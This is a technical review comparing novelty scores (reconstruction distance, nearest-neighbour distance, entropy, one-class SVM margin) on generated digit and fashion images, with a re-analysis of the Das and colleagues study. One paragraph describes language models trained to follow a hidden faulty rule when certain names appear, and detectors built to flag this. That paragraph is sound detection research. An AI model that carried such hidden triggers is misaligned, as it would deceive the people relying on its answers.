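If the weights add up to 1 and the kernel is Gaussian, the margin cannot exceed 1. But Das and colleagues report average margins in the hundreds, so their software must have used a different scale.

Chang and Lin's *LIBSVM*, the documentation for a support vector machine library, describes a version in which each weight lies between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to νn, where n is the number of points. scikit-learn builds on this library, and its five-point example confirms the scale. Weights of 1, 0.5, 0, 0 and 1 reproduce all five printed scores to within rounding, and they add up to 2.5, which equals νn.

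Das and colleagues trained on 55,000 images with ν = 0.15, so on this scale their weights would add up to 8,250. A margin of 400 would be 400/8,250, or about 0.048, on the original scale. For their combined set of 110,000 digit and clothing images, the weights would add up to 16,500, and the same margin would be about 0.024. Raw margins from the two training sets are therefore not comparable.

The large total allows values in the hundreds only if the codes are also fairly close together. If digit codes followed a standard bell curve in all 50 dimensions, a typical sum of similarities would be under 2, even with this scaling. The reported averages suggest that many of the 50 dimensions hardly vary between images, which is common in VAEs.

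The scikit-learn documentation describes the margin as a signed distance to the boundary, but under the formula in *LOSDD*, the margin must be divided by the length of w to give a true distance. In the five-point example, w has length 2.13, so the point at 1, which has a margin of −0.32, has a signed distance of −0.15. Dividing removes the dependence on the software's choice of scale, because the margin and w change by the same factor, but it doesn't change how a single classifier ranks outputs.

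### What the encoder leaves out

If two images have the same latent code, a classifier that takes only codes as input must give them the same margin, whatever the values of ν and γ.

Suppose the training images have four pixels in two columns, and the two pixels in each column always have the same brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white. An encoder can describe each image with two numbers, the average brightness of each column. A decoder can then rebuild every training image perfectly by copying each number to both pixels in its column.

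No training image has white pixels at the top left and bottom right and black pixels in the other two corners. Both columns of such an image have an average brightness of 0.5, so it gets the same code, and the same margin, as a plain grey image. If plain grey is common in the training data, the new image will score as ordinary too. Its reconstruction distance is 1, because the decoder returns plain grey and each of the four pixels is off by 0.5.

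Real encoders discard far more. A linear encoder that turns 784 pixels into 50 numbers leaves at least 734 independent directions in which an image can change without changing its code. Many of these changes would only add noise, but some could turn a digit into a new symbol. Nonlinear encoders have the same problem, as Bouman and Heskes noted.

Das and colleagues drew ordinary random codes for their test images and then disturbed the decoder, so the original codes contain no trace of the disturbance. The classifier can detect only what remains of it after the image goes back through the encoder. Average margins were still in the hundreds for images that people labelled novel but not creative, so many of these images must have had codes well inside the boundary.

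Another option is to look for signs of novelty inside the generating network. In *Towards Creativity Characterization of Generative Models via Group-based Subset Scanning*, Cintas, Das and colleagues (2022) compared each decoder unit's activity for a given image with its activity for ordinary images. They then searched for the group of images and units that stood out most, and repeated the search with pixels instead of units. The table shows AUROCs for detecting MNIST images that people had labelled creative.

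| What the researchers tested | Pixels | Decoder activity |
|---|---|---|
| Groups in which 50% of images were creative | 0.971 | 0.991 |
| Groups in which 10% of images were creative | 0.791 | 0.972 |
| Single images | 0.255 | 0.531 |

Decoder activity was much more informative than pixels when creative images were rare. But the comparison was biased towards decoder activity, because the researchers had produced many of the creative images by switching on inactive units in the decoder. The method was also close to chance on single images, so it is better at detecting that a batch contains something unusual than at scoring one output.

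### Balls and trees

Support vector data description (SVDD) encloses the data in a ball instead of separating them from the origin. *Peak Criterion for Choosing Gaussian Kernel Bandwidth in Support Vector Data Description* (2016) gives the squared distance of a point z from the centre of the ball as

dist²(z) = K(z, z) − 2 Σ αᵢ K(xᵢ, z) + Σ Σ αᵢ αⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The point is an outlier if its squared distance from the centre exceeds the squared radius. Without a kernel, the boundary is an ordinary ball, which can include large empty areas. A Gaussian kernel lets the boundary follow the shape of the data. K(z, z) is then always 1, and the last term is the same for every z, so only the middle term affects the ranking. With matching settings, SVDD learns the same weights as the one-class SVM and ranks outputs identically. Both methods give nearly the same score to all outputs far from the training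 data.

*Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes Deep SVDD as replacing the kernel with a neural network that learns to map ordinary data into the smallest possible ball. The novelty score is an input's distance from the centre of the ball. The network can learn which features matter, but it can also collapse, mapping every input to the centre so that new and familiar images all score zero. *Mitigating Convergence Collapse in Fixed-Target Anomaly Detectors via Kernel-Anchored Locality Regularization* (2026) is a recent attempt to prevent collapse in detectors that train towards a fixed target. Even without a complete collapse, the network may discard the feature that makes an image new, just as an encoder can.

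Isolation forests use random cuts instead of distances. Diers and Pigorsch explain that each tree repeatedly picks a feature and a cutting point at random until it has separated the individual data points. Outliers usually need fewer cuts. With points at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 100, for example, a random first cut has a 97% chance of separating 100 from the rest, while the point at 2 always needs at least two cuts. The forest's score depends on the average number of cuts over many trees. Cintas and colleagues list this score as an alternative to the one-class SVM margin, and low values of both point to novelty.

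A forest needs no kernel width, and its running time grows only linearly with dataset size. But it also fails to rank distant outputs. In the example, no cut can fall beyond 100, so outputs at 200 and 2,000 follow the same path through every tree and get the same score.

A forest also depends on its input features. Diers and Pigorsch ran theirs on a classifier's output probabilities, so it cannot separate the dogs from the trucks if the classifier gives both the same probabilities.

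### Results on large benchmarks

*MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested 14 methods on 2,446 datasets. The datasets are tables of numbers, not images. In 790, the anomalies are real problems such as fraud or equipment faults. Another 856 treat one class as ordinary and the others as anomalous, and the remaining 800 are synthetic. Every method was trained only on ordinary items, as one-class classifiers normally are.

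The table shows six of the methods. OutFormer is a network pretrained to detect outliers in new datasets in table form, and EGMM combines many density models built from bell curves.

| Method | Average rank out of 14 | Win rate against other methods |
|---|---|---|
| OutFormer | 4.84 | 69% |
| EGMM | 4.88 | 68% |
| Local outlier factor | 6.20 | 58% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 6.68 | 55% |
| One-class SVM | 8.15 | 44% |
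| Isolation forest | 9.56 | 34% |

The one-class SVM did worse than both neighbour-based methods. Its fixed kernel width may partly explain this, since the local outlier factor adjusts for spacing. But the researchers averaged each older method's results over many settings, and for the one-class SVM these included kernels that allow only a straight boundary. A well-chosen Gaussian kernel could do better.

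The choice of datasets also matters. Ding and colleagues argue that the previous standard benchmark, ADBench, mostly contains anomalies that stand out across many features. That favours plain nearest-neighbour distance, which was among the best methods there. An image that differs from the training data in one important feature is harder to detect and may be closer to what a search for new designs should find.

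Deep SVDD was not among the 14 methods. Except for the pretrained ones, the deep methods tested generally did worse than the older methods, partly because their results varied so much with their settings. *ICLAD* (2026) also reports that deep methods do not consistently beat strong older ones on tabular data, and *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (2026) still counts the one-class SVM and isolation forest among the competitive baselines.

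*Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports a smaller test that did include Deep SVDD, and the ranking of the methods changed between datasets. On records from a bank's marketing campaign, Deep SVDD had an AUROC of 0.650, compared with 0.617 for an isolation forest and 0.607 for a one-class SVM. On a second dataset the order was reversed, with 0.983 for the one-class SVM, 0.964 for the forest and 0.940 for Deep SVDD.

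## What happened when all four scores were run on the same images?

Das and colleagues ran all four scores on the outputs of small VAEs. Reconstruction distance and nearest-neighbour distance (kNS) were higher, on average, for images that people judged novel than for those they judged ordinary. The one-class margin and classifier entropy were less consistent, and the margin sometimes moved in the opposite direction from reconstruction distance. Some of the labelled images had already passed a filter based on three of the scores, which makes the agreement between the scores and people's judgements look stronger than it was.

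### How the researchers made unusual images

Das and colleagues wanted to make a generative model more creative without retraining it, and used the scores to check the results. Their idea came from brain-imaging studies that link creativity to stronger coupling between the default mode network, which is active in spontaneous thought, and the executive control network, which is active in focused tasks. As a rough equivalent, they switched on decoder neurons that would normally stay off, alongside those already on.

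The researchers trained one VAE on MNIST digits, one on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of ten kinds of fashion item, such as shirts and bags), and one on both sets together. Each encoder had three layers, with 1,000, 500 and 250 neurons, and produced a code of 50 numbers, or 100 for the combined set. The decoder had the same layers in reverse. To make an image, the researchers drew a random code, ran it through the decoder as far as the third layer, changed some neurons there, and ran the result through the rest of the decoder.

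Their main method, low-active switching, goes as follows:

1. For each neuron, find the share of training images that switch it on, and discard neurons that never come on.
2. Among the neurons that are off for the current image, keep those that training images rarely switch on (between the 1st and 15th percentiles).
3. Pick one of these at random, and add the ones most correlated with it until there are five.
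4. Set each of the five to twice its highest value in training.

According to Das and colleagues, such neurons matter little for reconstructing ordinary images and often encode features specific to particular examples. Switching them on may therefore add a rare feature at double strength to an otherwise familiar digit.

For comparison, the researchers used three other kinds of decoding. Random switching turned on any neurons that were off, noisy decoding added random noise to some neurons, and regular decoding changed nothing.

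### What people thought of the images

Nine annotators labelled about 500 images per dataset without knowing which method had produced each one. They had four labels to choose from:

- "Not novel or creative" meant similar to the training data.
- "Novel but not creative" meant different from the training data but apparently without meaning or use.
- "Creative" meant different from the training data and also meaningful or useful.
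- "Inconclusive" was for images that fitted none of these.

Images with the second or third label are novel, so a good novelty score should rank them above images with the first label. It doesn't have to separate creative images from those that are only novel.

The table shows the share of each method's images that got the two novel labels.

| Decoding | Digits: creative | Digits: novel only | Fashion: creative | Fashion: novel only | Both: creative | Both: novel only |
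|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-active switching | 39% | 50% | 27% | 52% | 26% | 54% |
| Random switching | 24% | 46% | 17% | 62% | 19% | 61% |
| Noisy | 17% | 7% | 19% | 9% | 25% | 22% |
| Regular | 10% | 3% | 13% | 8% | 23% | 17% |

Low-active switching produced the most creative images in every dataset, but it produced even more images that people found novel and pointless. The creative digits looked like symbols, while the creative fashion items were still recognisable as clothing or accessories, such as a shirt with one sleeve or a bag with a lopsided handle.

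The advantage of low-active switching nearly disappeared on the combined set, where 26% of its images were creative, compared with 23% for regular decoding. Its average reconstruction distance (D_r) was about three times as high, at 4.91 compared with 1.59, so it still produced many more novel images.

### Average scores for each label

The next table gives the published averages. The researchers computed kNS on latent codes with k = 5. They ran both a digit classifier and a fashion classifier on every image in the combined set, so that set has two entropies. "Ordinary" means "not novel or creative". A low margin suggests novelty, as do high values of the other three scores.

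| Images | Label | kNS | D_r | Entropy (bits) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Creative | 1.305 | 5.361 | 0.215 | 420 |
| Digits | Novel only | 1.291 | 5.486 | 0.265 | 435 |
| Digits | Ordinary | 1.100 | 3.084 | 0.100 | 492 |
| Digits | Inconclusive | 1.157 | 4.171 | 0.650 | 691 |
| Fashion | Creative | 1.378 | 5.650 | 0.126 | 342 |
| Fashion | Novel only | 1.367 | 5.751 | 0.218 | 489 |
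| Fashion | Ordinary | 1.224 | 3.667 | 0.137 | 435 |
| Fashion | Inconclusive | 1.309 | 5.197 | 0.289 | 525 |
| Both | Creative | 1.429 | 4.716 | 0.251 / 0.126 | 279 |
| Both | Novel only | 1.516 | 5.207 | 0.293 / 0.199 | 323 |
| Both | Ordinary | 1.263 | 3.284 | 0.273 / 0.169 | 416 |
| Both | Inconclusive | 1.453 | 5.453 | 0.463 / 0.228 | 541 |

Each of three datasets has two novel groups, which makes six comparisons with ordinary images. D_r and kNS correctly indicated greater novelty for the novel group in all six comparisons, the margin in five, and entropy in four.

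For creative images alone, D_r, kNS and the margin agreed everywhere. On digits, for example, the average D_r was 5.36 for creative images and 3.08 for ordinary ones, and the average margin was 420 for creative images and 492 for ordinary ones. D_r separated the two groups much more clearly than kNS did. Das and colleagues report that both scores had small standard deviations, about 20% of the average for D_r. If that figure holds within each label, the creative and ordinary digits were about 2.6 standard deviations apart on D_r but less than one apart on kNS.

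The average margin was positive for every label, and the lowest was 279. The unadjusted boundary would therefore classify the average creative image as familiar. The margin gave some information about the order of the groups, but its zero point did not separate them.

### Entropy and the creative images

Classifier entropy was higher for creative digits than for ordinary ones (0.215 bits vs. 0.100). For fashion images, it was slightly lower for creative images than for ordinary ones (0.126 vs. 0.137). On the combined set, it was lower for creative images under both classifiers.

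Even on digits, classifier entropy was low compared with its maximum of 3.32 bits. The creative images averaged 0.215 bits, about the entropy of an image with 98% of the probability on one digit and the rest shared equally among the others. With that average, at most about a fifth of them could have reached 1 bit, the entropy of an even split between two digits. So the classifier assigned most of these symbols to a single digit with high confidence, although people thought they no longer looked like digits.

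The Inception Score showed a similar pattern. Images from low-active switching scored between 7 and 8, compared with 9.9 for real test digits and 2.9 for random images. They scored closer to real digits than to random images because the classifier was still fairly confident in its predictions and the predicted digits varied.

The combined set adds a problem because each classifier was trained on only half of it. A plain shirt is an ordinary output of the combined model but unlike anything the digit classifier was trained on. This probably explains why the digit classifier's average entropy for ordinary images was 0.273 for the combined model and only 0.100 for the model trained on digits alone.

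Das and colleagues describe the typical creative image as having a low margin, a high D_r and a high kNS, but they leave out entropy. They also write that the scores' overall trend between creative and non-creative images is consistent across datasets, which is true of the other three scores but not of entropy.

Das and colleagues took a different view of entropy in an early version of the paper, where they called large distances combined with low-to-medium entropy a sufficient condition for novelty. This fits the fashion results better than the usual reading of high entropy as novel.

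### Novel but not creative

According to the published summary, images labelled "novel but not creative" lie between the ordinary and the creative ones. For D_r, kNS and the margin, this is true in only four of the nine cases in the table.

The clearest exception is the one-class margin on fashion images. The novel-only group averaged 489, further inside the boundary than the ordinary group at 435. By this score, the images that people found strange and pointless were more typical of the training data than the ones they found ordinary. D_r gave the opposite result, averaging 5.75 for the novel-only group and 3.67 for the ordinary group.

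D_r was also higher for the novel-only group than for the creative group in every dataset. The differences on digits and fashion were only 0.13 and 0.10, which could easily be due to chance given a spread of about 20% and roughly 100 to 160 images in each group. The difference on the combined set was 0.49, about four times its likely sampling error, so it is probably real.

An earlier annotation study by the same researchers, reported in the paper's appendix, gives some indication of which patterns are stable. It had ten different annotators and slightly different labels, with "garbage" in place of "novel but not creative". The researchers themselves call this study more problematic, because it gave annotators too many options and the categories were poorly chosen. But several of the odd results appeared in it as well:

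- The average margin for fashion images was 541 for garbage and just under 500 for images labelled "not creative".
- Entropy was again higher for creative images on digits (0.17 against 0.13) and lower on fashion (0.19 against 0.22).
- D_r was again higher for garbage than for creative images on the combined set (5.40 against 4.81), but slightly lower on digits and on fashion.

If the two studies shared many images, the second repeats only the labelling, not the scoring. It still makes it less likely that a few careless annotators produced the fashion margin or the change in entropy.

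The sharpest conflict between two scores was on the inconclusive images. In every dataset, these images had the highest average entropy, which should indicate the most novelty, and the highest average margin, which should indicate the least. On digits, no method had more than 1% of its images in this group. On the other two datasets, the group made up about 4% of the images, or roughly 20 per dataset if each method supplied the same number.

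### Averages for each decoding method

The appendix also gives average scores for 15,000 unlabelled images from each method. These figures don't depend on the annotators or the filter. The table shows the results with five neurons changed. It also includes interpolation, which decodes the midpoint between the codes of two training images from different classes.

| Decoding | Digits: D_r | Digits: margin | Fashion: D_r | Fashion: margin | Both: D_r | Both: margin |
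|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-active switching | 4.87 | 526 | 5.49 | 574 | 4.91 | 489 |
| Random switching | 4.21 | 551 | 4.93 | 775 | 4.68 | 584 |
| Noisy | 1.78 | 460 | 1.91 | 607 | 1.97 | 537 |
| Interpolation | 1.48 | 661 | 1.21 | 818 | 1.62 | 745 |

Images made by interpolation were the least novel by both scores, with the lowest D_r and the highest margin in every dataset. The researchers looked at the images and confirmed that they weren't novel.

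The scores gave conflicting results for random switching. Its D_r was more than twice that of noisy decoding in every dataset, which suggests more novelty, but its margin was also higher, which suggests less. The annotators' judgements matched D_r. They labelled 76% of the digits from noisy decoding ordinary, but only 30% of those from random switching.

On digits, the margin also wrongly ranked noisy decoding (460) as more novel than low-active switching (526). Someone looking for novelty would pick low-active switching if they used D_r, but noisy decoding if they used the margin, even though noisy decoding mostly produces ordinary digits.

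### Turning on more neurons

The researchers also varied the number of neurons they switched on, from 1 to 25. This is a useful test because the disturbance increases steadily while the model and the random codes stay the same. The fashion results are below. The latent distance is the distance from an image's code to the nearest training codes (k = 5), without the division used in kNS.

| Switching | Neurons | D_r | kNS on pixels | Latent distance | Margin |
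|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 2.97 | 1.17 | 0.38 | 657 |
| Random | 5 | 4.93 | 1.49 | 0.39 | 775 |
| Random | 10 | 5.45 | 1.57 | 0.40 | 805 |
| Random | 25 | 5.39 | 1.60 | 0.44 | 765 |
| Low-active | 1 | 3.77 | 1.33 | 0.38 | 679 |
| Low-active | 5 | 5.49 | 1.59 | 0.46 | 574 |
| Low-active | 10 | 5.70 | 1.63 | 0.49 | 467 |
| Low-active | 15 | 5.31 | 1.66 | 0.55 | 386 |
| Low-active | 25 | 4.24 | 1.56 | 0.62 | 251 |

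As the number of randomly switched neurons rose from 1 to 10, D_r rose from 2.97 to 5.45, which indicates a large increase in novelty. The margin rose from 657 to 805, which indicates a decrease in novelty. Nearest-neighbour distance rose clearly when measured on pixels but hardly at all when measured on codes.

With low-active switching, D_r and the margin disagreed at the other end of the range. From 10 neurons to 25, D_r fell from 5.70 to 4.24, suggesting that the images became less novel, but the margin fell from 467 to 251, suggesting that they became more novel. This time the latent distance agreed with the margin, rising from 0.49 to 0.62.

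Das and colleagues say D_r falls because the method runs out of low-active neurons and starts to switch on more regular ones, which reduces novelty. They also point out that switching on many neurons makes the outputs more alike, and can eventually make them all the same image. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with the margin, which should have risen if the images were becoming more ordinary. The second is compatible with both scores, because a single repeated image can be anywhere relative to the data.

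The other two datasets showed parts of the same pattern. Going from one to five random neurons raised both D_r and the margin on digits and on the combined set. Beyond five, the margin fell while D_r changed much less. With low-active switching on the combined set, going from 15 to 25 neurons lowered D_r from 4.91 to 4.45 and the margin from 281 to 94. But on digits, the two scores agreed from 10 low-active neurons upwards, as D_r rose slightly and the margin fell.

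The choice of score therefore affects how one tunes the method. To get the most novel fashion images, someone relying on D_r would stop at about 10 low-active neurons, while someone relying on the margin would use all 25.

### Combining the scores

Das and colleagues then tested whether the scores predict human labels better together than separately. They used logistic regression, which gives each score a weight, adds up the weighted scores and turns the total into a probability. They split the labelled fashion images into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine. The combination predicted the label correctly 71.0% of the time, compared with 60.7% for the best single score.

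The averages suggest why combining the scores should help on fashion images. D_r separates both novel groups from the ordinary one but doesn't distinguish creative images from merely novel ones. Entropy and the margin do, since both were clearly lower for the creative group. Using entropy this way means treating low values as a sign of creativity, whereas high values usually indicate novelty.

The 71.0% accuracy is harder to judge. The main text describes a choice between "creative" and "not creative". If "not creative" covers all the other labels, 71.0% is poor. No method had more than 27% of its fashion images labelled creative, so always answering "not creative" would be right at least 73% of the time.

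The appendix reports the same two percentages for the earlier study, where the regression had to choose between three labels (creative, not creative and garbage). The most common label covered about 42% of the fashion images, assuming equal numbers from each source, so an accuracy of 71.0% would be a real improvement on always guessing that label. The figures probably belong to this three-way task, unless the researchers balanced the two groups before running the two-way regression.

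In either case, the regression learned its weights from human labels, so unlike the four individual scores, it cannot be used on a new dataset without labels. The published figures also cover only one dataset. The weights may not transfer from fashion images to digits, because creative images had slightly lower entropy than ordinary ones among the fashion images but higher entropy among the digits.

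### Selecting images with the scores themselves

For each modified decoding method, the annotators saw a mixture of unselected images and images that had passed what Das and colleagues call a "creativity filter". To pass, an image had to meet these conditions:

- Its nearest-neighbour distances, on both pixels and codes, had to be unusually large.
- Its D_r had to be unusually large.
- Its entropy had to be above the average for real test images but below the average for random images, since very high entropy could indicate garbage.

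A distance counted as "unusually large" if it was above Q₂ + 1.75(Q₃ − Q₁), where Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ are the quartiles of that distance for regular outputs (Q₂ is the median). If the distances were normally distributed, fewer than 1% of regular outputs would exceed the threshold for any one distance.

The filter made the comparison between scores and labels partly circular. Every image that passed the filter already had a high D_r and large nearest-neighbour distances before labelling. If people labelled most of these images creative or novel, the average scores for those labels would rise. Some of the agreement between D_r and kNS could come from this selection. The margin was not part of the filter, so its agreement with the other two is somewhat better evidence.

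The published tables indicate that the labelled images were not typical outputs. Ordinary samples, with a quarter from each of the four decoding methods, would have had an average D_r of about 3.1. The labelled images averaged about 4.2, calculated by weighting each label's average by its share of the images. A gap remains whatever the proportions of the four methods.

The margin shows a similar mismatch. About nine in ten of the digits labelled "novel but not creative" came from low-active or random switching, again assuming equal numbers from each method. These digits had an average margin of 435, while unselected outputs of the two methods averaged 526 and 551. The label averages for the margin may therefore look better than they would on unselected images.

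The earlier study reported results for filtered and unfiltered images separately, so we can roughly judge how well the scores select for creativity. The table shows the results for low-active switching.

| Images | Creative, unfiltered | Creative, filtered | Garbage, unfiltered | Garbage, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 34% | 47% | 36% | 41% |
| Fashion | 18% | 29% | 53% | 42% |
| Both | 37% | 36% | 43% | 44% |

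The filter raised the share of creative images on digits and on fashion, but made no real difference on the combined set. On digits, it mainly removed images that annotators labelled "not creative" (down from 12% to 3%) or were unsure about (down from 18% to 9%). It did not remove garbage, whose share went up.

### Did the annotators agree with each other?

The researchers required only a weak consensus for a label. The threshold is more than three of nine annotators in the published text, but three or more in its table captions and in a workshop version by Das and colleagues. If all nine rated every image, the lower threshold excludes no images, because nine votes spread over four labels always give at least one label three votes. Two or even three labels can reach that threshold for the same image.

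For the earlier study, the researchers measured agreement using Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is how often two people who rated the same image chose the same label, and Pₑ is how often they would do so by chance, given how common each label is. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The reported values were −0.47 for digits, −0.46 for fashion and −0.38 for the combined set, which Das and colleagues interpret as low agreement.

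The three reported kappa values are impossible if all ten annotators rated every image. As *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains, Fleiss' kappa cannot fall below −1/(J − 1), where J is the number of ratings per image. The limit is −0.11 for ten ratings, −0.33 for four and −0.5 for three. All three values are below −0.33, so they are possible only if each image got two or three ratings.

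Even then, the negative kappas are hard to believe. A negative kappa means that people who looked at the same image agreed less often than people who looked at images chosen at random. But the labels depended strongly on how the researchers had made the image. In the same study, people labelled 83% of the digits from regular decoding "not creative", but only 12% of those from low-active switching. Differences that large should make people agree more often about the same image than about different ones. A mistake in the calculation seems more likely than such extreme disagreement, so the real level of agreement in that study is unknown. The researchers don't give a kappa for the final study.

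### Small models and averages

The models were small even for 2020. They used fully connected layers and worked with 784-pixel images. Das and colleagues also tried low-active switching on faces and on ArtGAN, a network trained on paintings. In some examples, the method seems to add sunglasses to a face or turn part of a landscape into a waterfall, but they left the full analysis and human evaluation of these images to later work. The results for the four scores therefore cover only digits and fashion items.

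They are also averages over groups, so they don't show how often two scores agree about a particular image. D_r and kNS could both be higher on average for creative images and still flag largely different ones. Rank correlations between the scores would measure this agreement, but the published comparison doesn't include any.

No later study appears to have run all four scores on the outputs of a modern generator. The closest follow-up, by Cintas and colleagues, reused the same labelled digits and fashion images and added ArtGAN.

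Recent work on creative image generation mostly relies on other measures. Golan and colleagues compared images with text descriptions of familiar kinds in a shared feature space, and also counted how many images GPT-4o could not identify. *Creative Image Generation with Diffusion Models* (2026) had people compare its images side by side with ConceptLab's, and 75% preferred its vehicles as more creative. In *Estimating Image Creativity*, Chhetri, Healey and Baghbanijam (2026) tested an anomaly score against people's novelty ratings, but they used 45 pictures from the web instead of generated images. The score, which treated CIFAR-10 images as normal, did not rise with the ratings.

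## When do the scores agree, and why?

Two novelty scores tend to agree if they use the same features of an output, or if the output differs from the training data in every way they measure. Otherwise they can rank the same outputs in nearly opposite orders, even if both work as intended. Combining scores helps when each one detects something the others miss, but averaging several versions of the same score changes very little.

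### Five outputs in a plane

Suppose the training data are six points on a horizontal line, with class A at x = −3, −2 and −1 and class B at x = 1, 2 and 3. An output can be anywhere in the plane, at (x, y). The four scores work as follows:

- The autoencoder moves each output straight up or down onto the line, so D_r is the output's distance above or below it.
- kNS uses k = 1. Every training point is 1 unit from its nearest neighbour, so kNS is the distance from the output to the nearest training point.
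- The classifier gives class B the probability 1/(1 + exp(−2x)). With two classes, the highest possible entropy is 1 bit.
- The one-class margin is the average of exp(−distance²) over the six training points, minus 0.231. That is the lowest average at any training point, so no training point falls outside the boundary.

| Output | Position | D_r | kNS | Entropy (bits) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
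| (2, 0) | On a training point | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | +0.058 |
| (0, 0) | In the gap between the classes | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | −0.102 |
| (10, 0) | On the line, far beyond the data | 0 | 7 | 0.00 | −0.231 |
| (2, 2) | Above class B | 2 | 2 | 0.13 | −0.226 |
| (0, 2) | Above the gap | 2 | 2.24 | 1.00 | −0.229 |

D_r depends only on height, so it is zero for (0, 0) and (10, 0), even though neither is a training point. Entropy depends only on the output's distance from the border between the classes, so it is lower for (10, 0) than for (2, 0), an exact copy of a training point.

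kNS and the margin respond to departures in any direction, and here they rank the five outputs identically. With unevenly spaced training data they might not, because only kNS adjusts for spacing. The margin also barely distinguishes (2, 2) from (10, 0), while kNS is 2 for one and 7 for the other.

Only (0, 2) looks novel on all four scores. It is off the line, some distance from every training point, and halfway between the classes. An output on the line would have a D_r of zero, and one well to the left or right of the gap would have low entropy.

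The correlations between the scores depend heavily on which outputs are included. Over all five outputs, the rank correlation of kNS is 0.29 with D_r and −0.32 with entropy. Without the output (10, 0), these rise to 0.89 and 0.45. A published correlation between two scores therefore also depends on the items used to compute it.

### Scores that share an input

Sasli, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet*, computed 16 anomaly scores for astronomical spectra, which record how much light an object gives off at each wavelength. Their classifier recognises seven kinds of object, such as types of supernova, and condenses each spectrum into 192 numbers. The scores come in four families:

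- Four uncertainty scores, including entropy, use the classifier's output.
- Six distance scores include nearest-neighbour distance and several forms of Mahalanobis distance.
- Four density scores include an isolation forest, the local outlier factor, and the error from reconstructing the 192 numbers with principal component analysis.
- Two hybrid scores draw on the classifier's two levels of categories and on a separate reconstruction for each class.

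The scores fell into closely correlated groups. Rank correlations were above 0.96 among the uncertainty scores, above 0.91 among the Mahalanobis distances, and above 0.94 among the density and reconstruction methods. The last group probably excludes the local outlier factor, which the researchers list among the three least correlated scores. Reconstruction error and density have different formulas, but here both were calculated from the same 192 numbers and ranked the spectra almost identically.

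Language models show a similar pattern. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained others. They tested whether detectors trained only on easy, correct answers could flag the faulty behaviour.

Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 when applied to the same internal activations. Mahalanobis distance also had a correlation of 0.99 with a count of features that had never been active in the correct examples. But its correlation was only 0.60 with the local outlier factor applied to estimates of how much each part of the network affected the answer. Since changing the scoring rule alone had left the correlation at 0.97, the change of input probably explains most of the drop.

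These are correlations between the detectors' AUROCs across datasets and network layers. They show that the detectors succeeded on the same tasks, but the detectors may still have flagged different answers.

Lee and colleagues compared scores for individual images, using a version of Glow to estimate densities from the same VGG16 features they used for nearest-neighbour distances. On real images, the correlation between neighbour distance and low density was 0.93. On generated images, where they used the Rarity Score instead of plain distance, the correlation with low density was 0.82.

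The correlation for generated images excludes those with no Rarity Score, which were about three in ten of the unmodified generator's faces. It therefore doesn't measure how well the two scores agree on these images, which would matter most in a search for novelty.

In the plane, agreement between the scores depends as much on their inputs as on their formulas. If kNS used only x, the autoencoder's latent code, then (2, 2) would have a kNS of 0, just like the exact copy, and the rank correlation between kNS and D_r would fall from 0.29 to −0.30. When Das and colleagues switched on random neurons, the margin and D_r moved in opposite directions, perhaps partly because they computed the margin on latent codes and D_r on pixels.

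The signals in Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026), *CITADEL*, agreed much less. The system monitors wireless sensors in factories for jamming, including kinds of attack that it has never met. It combines three signals:

- The reconstruction signal measures how much the classifier's probabilities change after an autoencoder and a diffusion model have rebuilt the input.
- The energy score, computed from the classifier's logits, is high when the classifier is unsure.
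- The feature distance is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest known class in the classifier's features.

| Pair of signals | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction and energy | −0.16 |
| Reconstruction and feature distance | 0.27 |
| Energy and feature distance | 0.42 |

The highest correlation is between the two signals that come directly from the same classifier. The signals being compared are close relatives of D_r, classifier entropy and distance, but unlike D_r, the reconstruction signal ignores any reconstruction error that leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged.

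### Distance from the data

Scores usually agree more on items very different from the training data. Shin and Kim (2026) tested 18 detectors on networks trained on ImageNet in *Don't Replace, Complement*. Their "near" test images show new kinds of object that resemble known ones, and their "far" images are more obviously different. The table gives AUROCs for one of the networks. GEN is a score related to classifier entropy.

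| Detector | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| GEN | 0.763 | 0.914 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.739 | 0.907 |

An AUROC is the share of pairs that a score ranks correctly, so two scores with AUROCs of a and b must both rank at least a + b − 1 of the pairs correctly. GEN and nearest-neighbour distance therefore agree on at least 82% of the far pairs and at least 50% of the near pairs.

Shin and Kim attribute the gap to the features that the images activate. A far image activates few of the features typical of the class the network assigns it to, while a near image activates them about as much as a real member of the class does. Most scores therefore provide little basis for distinguishing near images from real members.

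The four families rarely all agreed when Sasli and colleagues tested them on 289 spectra from 11 kinds of object kept out of the classifier's training. They averaged the ranks within each family and set each threshold so that 1% of ordinary spectra would exceed it.

| Family | AUROC | Unfamiliar spectra caught |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.718 | 22 |
| Hybrid | 0.796 | 26 |
| Density | 0.881 | 80 |
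| Distance | 0.882 | 86 |

The four families together caught 106 different spectra, but only 7 were caught by all four. Density and distance overlapped much more. Their separate counts add up to 166, so both must have caught at least 60 of the 106.

According to Sasli and colleagues, all four families respond strongly to events unlike any known class. Their example is the only long gamma-ray burst in the test set. Novae were much harder to detect. They are eruptions in a kind of double star already among the known classes, and their spectra can look like those of that class. Together, the four families detected only 4 of 67 nova spectra.

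All four families missed 183 of the 289 unfamiliar spectra, so they agreed far more often in missing an unfamiliar object than in finding one. An output rated ordinary by every score may still be a new kind of object that resembles a known one.

The scores can also disagree on outputs far from the training data. The output at (10, 0) is the farthest of the five from the training points, but its D_r and entropy are both zero. Bouman and Heskes found this problem in autoencoders, and Hein and colleagues found it in classifiers. The problem may not arise with benchmark images because they usually differ from the training data in many ways at once.

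### Direction of departure

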